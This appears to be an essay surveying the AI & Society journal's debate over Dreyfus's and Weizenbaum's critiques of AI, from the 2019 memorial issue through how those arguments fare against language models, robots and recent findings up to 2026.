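Dreyfus died in April 2017, and the journal published a memorial issue in 2019. The publisher's contents page, *Special Issue* (2019), lists 23 articles. Gill's editorial summarised the papers and honoured Weizenbaum. It restated Weizenbaum's distinction between judgment and calculation for machine learning.

Gill argued that judgment means "finding a coherence among often conflicting and yet creative possibilities", and that nobody can reduce this to calculation. He was replying to some people's claim that, given enough data and fast enough processors, machines would reach better judgments than people. The judgment he had in mind was that of doctors, engineers and craftspeople, who take data from many sources and decide how accurate, relevant and acceptable the data are. He added that their judgment changes as their profession does.

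The conclusion does not follow from the description, because a program can look for coherence among conflicting possibilities. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard published one called ECHO, which chose between rival scientific theories by working out which hypotheses fitted best with the evidence and with one another. Gill could answer that Thagard supplied the judgment himself, since he had to tell ECHO which hypotheses explained or contradicted which findings. That is a better argument, but it repeats Dreyfus's argument about relevance and is just as weak against a program that learns from examples.

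David Casacuberta and Ariel Guersenzvaig had a more specific objection to learning from examples. In Gill's summary, they begin with Dreyfus's view that ethical skill develops like other skills. A beginner follows the maxim never to lie, whereas an expert sees when a situation calls for a lie. The expert also feels satisfaction or regret about the outcome, and other experts have to share that response to some extent. A neural network that predicts who will repay a debt or commit another crime finds patterns in past decisions. If those decisions discriminated against a racial group, the network will learn to discriminate too, because nobody can derive what ought to happen from a record of past events.

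This is a good objection to using past decisions as the standard of fairness. It is a weaker objection to machines as such, because people also learn their morals partly from what others have done, and they can use some of what they learned to criticise the rest. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig did not rule out a fair algorithm, but they thought it would need something like general intelligence, and that both experts and ordinary citizens should scrutinise its decisions.

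### "The Last Dream"

The issue also included Weizenbaum's paper "The Last Dream", with an introduction by Göranzon. The title refers to the dream of building an artefact that works like the human mind. According to Gill, Weizenbaum wanted to ask whether there are aspects of reality that science alone cannot tell us about. He also asked whether some knowledge is dangerous and, if so, whether any should be forbidden.

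Göranzon introduced the paper by comparing Alan Turing with René Descartes. He wrote that Turing believed computers would imitate human behaviour perfectly by 2000. Turing had in fact predicted only that, by about then, an average interrogator would misidentify the machine at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. Descartes had set a harder test, in which a machine must speak and act sensibly without depending on its programmer, and he thought no machine could pass it. Göranzon then presented ELIZA as Weizenbaum's attack on Turing's position.

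Weizenbaum's question about forbidden knowledge is more urgent if the dream might come true, and he never said it could not. In the same issue, Mihai Nadin recalls another of Weizenbaum's concerns, that as programs grow larger and more entangled, it becomes very difficult to tell a desired result from a malfunction with extreme consequences. Of all the older arguments in the journal, this one comes closest to Bostrom's worry about control, and it does not depend on any theory of the body.

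### Brödner on sensors and living bodies

Göranzon treated Descartes as an ally, but Peter Brödner, a German professor of information systems, thought AI had inherited a mistake from him. *Coping with Descartes’ error in information systems* (Brödner 2018) argued that Descartes and his successors in AI recognised only one way of knowing the world, through concepts and propositions. In his view, people first deal with the world through skilled action and only later put some of what they know into words, usually when something goes wrong, so a program contains only the part they have put into words.

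Brödner thought that engineers who responded by giving machines bodies had misunderstood what a body is. An organism maintains itself by metabolism, needs things from its surroundings, and feels well or ill depending on whether it gets them. Things have meaning for it because it acts on those needs. Sensors and motors let a machine move automatically but give it no needs, so its purposes have to come from its designers.

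He used the philosopher Charles Peirce's theory of signs to explain what the computer lacks. For Peirce, a sign involves a physical mark, the object it refers to, and the meaning that somebody gives to the connection. A computer has the marks, as electrical signals, and instructions for transforming them. Adding a sensor only gives it more signals, so the person who reads the screen still has to connect them to objects and give them meaning.

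If Brödner is right, a nursing robot does not care about its patient, but it might still notice a fall sooner than a nurse would. His argument is about meaning and experience, so he needed a further argument to show that machines are limited in what they can do. He tried to supply one with abduction, Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Thales worked out the height of a pyramid by comparing its shadow with that of an upright stick, and Brödner thought that seeing such a likeness takes tacit skill that no computer has. Because this claim is about what machines can produce, a machine that produced good new hypotheses would refute it, even if the machine had no metabolism.

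Brödner also rejected the word "intelligence" for machines. It comes from the Latin *intellegere*, to gain insight, and he thought that only the programmers do that, and that what people call the machine's intelligence is the programmers' "coagulated" knowledge. This account suits an expert system better than a neural network. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played far better than the people who built it. Brödner himself complained that the behaviour of neural networks is opaque and hard to assess, which is hard to explain if that behaviour consists of knowledge their designers put there.

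Brödner concluded that enthusiasts and alarmists about superintelligence were both deceiving themselves by treating computers as if they were like humans. This does not follow for the alarmists because, as Geist had already pointed out, a planner without self-awareness could be the more dangerous kind. More persuasively, Brödner argued that people who cannot tell whether an opaque system's answer is valid have to trust it blindly, which he considered ethically unacceptable.

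### Collins and Dreyfus on bodies and societies

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, had argued with Dreyfus at conferences for years. In his memorial piece, he recalled that they both enjoyed the arguments and that neither ever changed the other's mind. They agreed that intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, but Dreyfus thought people acquire it through bodily practice, while Collins thought they acquire it mainly by belonging to a society and speaking its language.

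Collins, in *The New Orthodoxy*, used cycling to explain the difference. Dreyfus had observed that cyclists who start to watch how they balance risk falling off. Collins replied that this is only because human brains are too slow to balance by consulting rules. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, the bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could follow written instructions. Engineers have also built machines that balance a bicycle. Riding in traffic, however, requires knowing the local conventions, which differ between China and America. Collins saw no foreseeable way for a machine to learn them. He thought Dreyfus had missed the distinction because his examples of skill, such as hammering, would apply to a rabbit nearly as well as to a person.

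Collins argued that an individual needs very little body to take part in human life, provided that other members of the society have ordinary bodies and talk about what they do with them. Colour-blind people answer written questions about colour as convincingly as people with normal sight, because they have heard others talk about colour all their lives. A sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists passed as one of them when physicists questioned him. These tests support his argument as far as conversation goes, but they do not show how little body would be enough, since the colour-blind people and the sociologist all had working bodies and ordinary childhoods. The tests also did not measure practical skill, and a person can talk like a physicist without being able to build a detector.

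Dreyfus granted in a published exchange that both sides had a point, but he still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, complained that Collins had read Dreyfus as rejecting every possible form of AI. Selinger was right about the later Dreyfus, who had said in 1992 that nobody had proved that AI was impossible.

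Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, made the equally conditional claim that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone found a way to embed it in social life. He added that nobody knew how to do this. He proposed that the test could consist of editing short passages. His example was a sentence saying that his spell-checker would correct "weerd processor" but not "world processor". A human editor would leave both phrases alone because the sentence is about the mistakes.

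Collins's view makes the task of AI easier because the machine no longer needs a human body, but harder because it has to learn from a human community. He called fluent speech a practice in its own right, so by his account a machine could acquire a great deal of tacit knowledge from talk alone. In *Artifictional intelligence* (2018), he argued that deep learning had not yet reached that point, and that the greater danger for now was that people would surrender to stupid computers.

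### Intuition and improvisation

Collins accepted Dreyfus's account of how individuals use a skill but objected to what it left out. Other contributors questioned the account itself. Massimo Negrotti pointed out that Dreyfus, in his stages of skill, identified when intuition appears but did not explain what it is. In Gill's summary, Negrotti suggests, much as Feigenbaum had, that the brain may still be applying rules quickly in the background. An expert's personal rules would then combine the rules she learned and remain broadly consistent with them, because otherwise her decisions would fail. Negrotti added that nobody becomes an intuitive expert without learning the rules first.

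That last claim is too strong. Children speak their first language fluently before anyone teaches them grammar. And, as Dreyfus had argued with his example of the planets, consistency with a rule does not prove that the brain applies it. Negrotti's quotation from the composer Jean-Philippe Rameau supports Dreyfus at least as much as it supports Negrotti. Rameau advised composers to forget the rules while composing and return to them only when their ear failed them. Still, Negrotti was right that Dreyfus had described intuition without explaining it.

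Steve Torrance and Frank Schumann thought even Dreyfus's description of expertise was wrong. Dreyfus's expert is absorbed in the activity and has no sense of a self directing it. Torrance and Schumann drew on enactivism, the theory that living beings make sense of the world by acting in it, to study jazz improvisers. They found that improvisers become more aware of what they are doing as they improve. A pianist's attention shifts from the keys to the melody, form and feeling of the music. The player acts on these directly, without deliberating, and forms new aims in the moment that express a self.

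Their account is plausible for jazz, where a player who hears something new has to decide what to do with it. It is harder to reconcile with the case of the chess master Julio Kaplan, who played well while adding numbers, so mindfulness may matter more in some skills than in others. Either way, the correction does little to support symbolic AI, since a pianist can be fully aware of a phrase without being able to state a rule that would generate it.

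### Dreyfus's mistake about speech

Nadin conceded that Dreyfus had been wrong to say computers could not recognise speech. He called this an incidental misreading and thought the important question was what happens when people start to regard themselves as machines.

The mistake matters to Dreyfus's wider argument. According to White, Dreyfus in 1965 considered pattern recognition the most fundamental of the areas he examined, because progress in the others depended on it. He also sorted problems into four types and held that machines could not, in principle, solve the fourth, which included translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns. Speech recognition belongs to this type because it requires recognising words despite background noise and differences in voice and accent. His defenders can say that it succeeded through statistical methods and learning, not the hand-written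 rules he attacked. They can keep his criticism of symbolic AI this way, but they must give up his claim that machines in general cannot solve such problems.

Ignacy Sitnicki openly gave up that claim. He agreed with Dreyfus that symbols cannot fully capture human intelligence, which is partly intuitive and instinctive, but he thought general machine intelligence might be feasible. It would probably be a simulated form rather than the human kind. He then asked how similar the two would be, and what would happen to people if machine intelligence became dominant. Whether it matters that the intelligence is simulated depends on the task. It does not matter for proving a theorem, because a simulated proof is still a proof, but a machine might simulate hope without hoping for anything.

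### Three kinds of scepticism

Contributors to these two volumes disagreed partly because they doubted different things. Some doubted that anyone could build a thinking machine. Cathrine Hasse went furthest. She argued that human learning is bodily and collective, which, in Gill's summary, lets her uphold the claim that AI will never produce "truly thinking machines". Mark Coeckelbergh called Dreyfus's arguments against human-like general intelligence "still highly relevant". Collins held only that nobody knew how to build a thinking machine without making it a member of a society. Sitnicki thought one might be possible. Negrotti denied only that AI was the right way to understand human thought, and he welcomed its useful results.

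Brödner mainly doubted whether "intelligence" is the right word for what computers do. No performance could prove him wrong about that, since he would credit it to the programmers, so his choice of word does not help predict what a machine will be able to do. Hasse's "truly" carries a similar risk. If a machine did everything a thinking person does, she could still say it was not truly thinking, but her claim would then be about the word rather than about what people can build.

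Weizenbaum, Gill, Brödner, Collins, and Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig all thought it harmful to hand judgment to machines, but technical progress would weaken some of their objections more than others. Collins feared that people would defer to machines that were not clever enough, so his worry should shrink as machines improve. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig might accept a machine that could tell a just decision from a customary one. Brödner would want the machine to make its reasoning transparent. Weizenbaum's objection would remain even if the machine met all these conditions, because he thought a machine's decision about a person rests on grounds that nobody ought to accept.

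## Whether the arguments hold against language models, 2020–2026

### Learning without written rules

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts a token's numbers using the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. In training, an algorithm slightly changes the network's connection strengths to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. They then train the model on examples of good answers and reinforce answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Developers write the training procedure but don't write rules about particular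 objects such as pens and boxes.

Dreyfus's argument against rules therefore doesn't apply to language models. He thought no programmer could list in advance which features of a situation matter, but a language model doesn't need such a list. A mention of James Bond earlier in the text changes the numbers that represent "pen", which changes what the network predicts. But the model still has no living body and no childhood in a society, and nobody can hold it responsible for a decision, so the arguments that rest on those facts need a separate answer.

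Writing outside the journal, the phenomenologists Durt, Froese and Fuchs grant in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that practical advances have made some of the classic sceptical arguments obsolete. They answer Dreyfus's argument about relevance by saying that language models now "seem to know which facts are relevant" in many situations.

Durt and colleagues attribute language models' humanlike writing to the nature of language, not to any likeness between the model and a person. People use words as part of what they are doing and feeling, and they often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. Each word narrows what can sensibly follow. This leaves patterns in what people write, and a model can learn and recombine them without having had the experiences. The three researchers gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a question from a pandemic survey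 about strange or unfamiliar experiences. The answer described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and could easily have come from a human respondent.

On this account, text is a partial record of embodied life. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, an earlier version of the paper, Durt, Froese and Fuchs add that models succeed by relying on common patterns, which usually makes their output stereotyped. That described GPT-3 reasonably well, but it is hard to apply to a model that helps find a new algorithm.

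### The option Dreyfus missed

*What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025), also published outside the journal, uses chess to find the gap in Dreyfus's reasoning. Dreyfus had considered three ways for a computer to play well. It could follow every possible line of play, which is hopeless because there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as the Nimrod computer did in 1951 for nim, a game in which players take turns removing matchsticks from rows. Nimrod always left its opponent with rows whose total, in a special binary sum, was zero, which guarantees a win, but nobody knew a shortcut like that for chess. Or it could search only the promising moves, using rules of thumb from strong players, but Dreyfus thought such players could not put what they knew into rules.

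IBM's Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 past grandmaster games. When a position matched a stored one, the program gave a bonus to moves that had worked for strong players, judging by how their games had ended. An explicit program could therefore draw on know-how that the grandmasters had never put into words. Martin and Williams call this the neglected alternative and see ChatGPT as a later example.

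They go too far in suggesting that Deep Blue's store of games was an early large language model. Deep Blue could look up only positions that had already occurred, whereas a language model has to continue sentences that nobody has written before. In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother doubted that a network could generalise as people do unless it had a brain-like structure, a body and needs. For written language, a vast supply of human examples turned out to be a substitute for these.

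The philosopher Lowney (2026) argues in *AI and Body Knowing* that the success of neural networks vindicates the tradition because it strongly supports Polanyi's account of how people know things. On this view, Polanyi's description of tacit knowing anticipated such networks while computer scientists were still concentrating on symbols and rules. But Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge separates people from machines. If a network has something that works like tacit knowledge, he was wrong to draw that distinction, even though he was right about how people know things.

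Schuering and Schmid were more cautious in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024). They looked at hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, and concluded that these had come closer to disproving Dreyfus on common sense but had not done so. Their examples are not demanding, since a voice assistant that reports nearby traffic needs live data and a location more than it needs common sense. They also object that a system with moral rules written by experts only imitates moral reasoning. This is a fair criticism of such a system, but it does not apply to a model that learned from examples. Finally, they attribute to Dreyfus the view that AI could never have common sense, which is a stronger claim than he held by 1992.

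### Tacit knowledge in the journal since 2020

Papers in the journal have mostly extended the older arguments. In 2023 its managing editor, Satinder Gill, brought together a special issue on tacit knowledge that grew out of a 2019 Cambridge conference, held before ChatGPT existed. She thinks tacit knowledge arises between people as they adjust to one another in rhythm, gesture and voice, and she calls this tacit engagement. It includes knowing when to do something as well as how. In *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures* (2023), she objects that people have long treated tacit knowledge as something inside an individual.

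She identifies something that a typed conversation lacks, though the lack matters far more to two dancers than to someone asking about a tax form. She is less convincing when she describes much of contemporary AI as a machine of "discrete states and discrete rules". A computer runs a language model in discrete steps, but nobody wrote the model's knowledge into those steps as rules, so the description fits an expert system better.

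Gill also doubts that making algorithms transparent will solve the problems they cause. In Japanese Bunraku theatre, the audience can see the puppeteers but soon pays attention only to the puppets. Weizenbaum's secretary responded similarly to ELIZA, even though she knew it was a program.

Gill (2023), in *AI & society, knowledge, culture and communication*, summarises the rest of the issue. Mihály Héder notes that an automated car is too complex for any one of its designers to understand, and suggests testing which systems people feel able to predict, rather than publishing ever more detail about their design. Ignacio Nieto and Marcelo Velasco used tablets to connect women in a psychiatric institution with their families and with students at the school next door. They doubt that a machine could take a person's place in this, partly because a vulnerable patient may come to expect support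 from it. Melvin Chen recommends that people confused by a complicated causal question defer in the end to specialists and their tacit knowledge. This is sensible as long as there are still specialists and they are better than machines at such questions.

The journal's 2025 editorial, *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, repeats the lesson of the expert-systems years that explicit knowledge can go into a computer but tacit knowledge "presents major problems". This was true when knowledge engineers relied on interviewing experts, but it is out of date as a claim about computers in general, because a neural network can learn from what experts did even if they could not explain it.

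In *Beyond symbol processing*, Rasmus Gahrn-Andersen (2025), a Danish researcher on language and cognition, discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that language models have "agency without intelligence". Floridi had asked an earlier version of ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to give the correct answer, Laura. Floridi also remarked that models keep learning from most such errors. It is therefore risky to base a theory on a model's mistakes, since the next version may not make them.

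Gahrn-Andersen (2026), in *Human languaging and large language models*, avoids that risk by starting from biology. Living things, unlike machines, produce and maintain themselves. He uses "languaging" for the linguistic activity of living beings whose bodies and histories have developed together, so a language model cannot take part in it. Because this follows from the definition, no conversation with a model could count against it. His other claim is easier to check. He argues that language models differ from ordinary tools because they respond to their users, behave less predictably and can be used in almost any situation, and that they therefore shape how their users think.

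Another paper in the journal, "AGI Imagined", concerns general machine intelligence, a machine's ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Mind behind machine* (2025), the paper argues that the kind of general intelligence people build will depend heavily on the theory of mind they adopt. Language models give some reason to doubt this, because their developers trained them to predict text and the results went well beyond what most linguists and computer scientists had expected from statistics.

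### Insight without a body

Mathematics is a good test of whether insight needs a body, because a proof is correct or incorrect whoever produced it. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its model Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Working within the contest's time limit and writing its proofs in ordinary language, the model solved five of the six problems, and the official graders gave it 35 of 42 points.

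The people who set contest problems already know the solutions, so the medal does not show that a machine can find something new. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example. It describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, a test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

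Martin and Williams tried ChatGPT on logic proofs and decided that deduction was not its strongest suit, a judgment that the Olympiad result has made outdated. AlphaEvolve fits their idea of a partnership better, since people chose the problems and wrote the tests. But it still casts doubt on Brödner's claim that computers cannot form new hypotheses, because searching for an algorithm requires guessing which idea might work before there is any proof that it does. The results do not cover hypotheses about the physical world, where a program usually cannot check a guess by itself.

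Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that a computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and the rules are explicit, so a defender can point out that mathematics is a formal subject. But Dreyfus also held that people solve the harder formal problems by a kind of insight that step-by-step search cannot replace. Olympiad problems seem to be of that kind, because there are far too many possible steps to try them all, and a system with no body can evidently do what insight does. A stronger defense is that the models learned from mathematics written by people with bodies. These results leave open whether mathematics could have begun without embodied people.

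AI has been less reliable at long pieces of ordinary work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR, Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but they succeeded at fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. The task length at which the best models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so there was no reason to treat four hours as a lasting limit.

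The critics' theory predicts only part of this pattern. The length of a task does not measure the judgment it requires, since a hand calculation can take hours and the Swedish forest staff saw an error at once. The models also did worse at messy tasks, such as those without clear feedback, which is closer to what the critics would expect. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so their progress was not limited to tasks that require only calculation.

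### Driving and housework

Collins doubted that a machine could learn the local conventions of traffic. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in China and America. Their operators restrict them to certain areas and keep staff available to help, so the cars are not full members of a driving society, but they handle much of what Collins thought machines could not.

Manual skill has been harder to achieve. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind robot played 29 people. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced players. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. It had learned partly from people steering robots by remote control, which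 applies the option Dreyfus missed to movement. Both results are more than a year old, so they show only the minimum that robots can do now.

Neither robot has needs. That supports Brödner's description of machines, but it weakens any claim that a machine must have needs to acquire a bodily skill. Dreyfus could still say that the robot has no reason of its own to want a tidy kitchen.

### Measured loss of skill

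Gullers and Cooley had claimed that people lose a skill when a machine exercises it for them, but for decades the journal had little beyond testimony to support this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) now provides measurements from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

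Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the study is about losing a skill rather than failing to acquire one.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so fatigue or haste could explain part of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Still, Cooley would have predicted the result, and it concerns the doctors who would have to notice when the AI had missed something.

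Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, are more concerned about beginners. They use the Dreyfus stages of skill to argue that AI may take over the work through which novices used to develop intuition. They propose an apprenticeship in which a human mentor decides how the novice uses AI, so that it helps build judgment instead of replacing practice. They offer no measurements to support the argument, but employers could try the proposal.

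### Performance and understanding

Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they wanted to compare machines fairly with people and not judge them by human peculiarities. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that their conclusion depends on functionalism, the theory that what a system does determines whether it has a mind.

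Many critics now reply this way. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, accepts that AI's achievements are extraordinary but calls them performance, in contrast to the "inhabited intelligence" of living beings with memories, emotions and responsibilities. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, instead distinguishes a Turing test that uses only words from one in which a robot must also match people's abilities to sense and move. He places language models under the first test and holds that words connect to the world only in a system that could pass the second.

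The critics may be right that performance does not prove understanding. Even a program as simple as ELIZA gave people the impression of a mind, and a language model trained on human conversation will talk about fear whether or not it feels any. But Dreyfus also predicted that programs without a background of common sense would fail at translation and at recognising patterns, which people could test. A critic who accepts every success and adds only that the machine did not understand what it was doing no longer predicts what machines will fail to do. That critique cannot help a hospital decide which tasks to keep for doctors, or help a government judge whether to expect a dangerous machine.

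Some researchers still make claims that can be tested. USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, reports work by the neuroscientist Akila Kadambi, who uses displays of dots in which people readily see a human figure. AI systems struggled to see the figure and in some cases mistook the dots for constellations. Kadambi attributes this to a lack of bodily experience. This explanation implies that systems without such experience will keep failing, so it would be weakened if a disembodied model learned to see the figures from more examples.

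The distinction between performance and understanding matters more to Weizenbaum's argument, which never depended on machines failing. If a machine does not understand what a prison sentence is like, a prisoner has a reason to object to its decision even when a human judge would have made the same one.

Recent papers in the journal extend this question of authority to superintelligence, without assuming it is impossible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce it. In his view, even a friendly superintelligence would have power over people as owners do over pets, and people would be free only as long as it allowed. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, departs from the journal's tradition and asks whether this would be so bad. He argues that the right kind of agent would leave people as much freedom as possible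 and interfere only for good reasons. He compares it to an advanced and benevolent alien civilisation, and finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. He is not confident that a machine would be the right kind of agent, but he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the machine works and worse if they do not. The second case is more likely, because developers already struggle to explain why a large neural network gives a particular answer.
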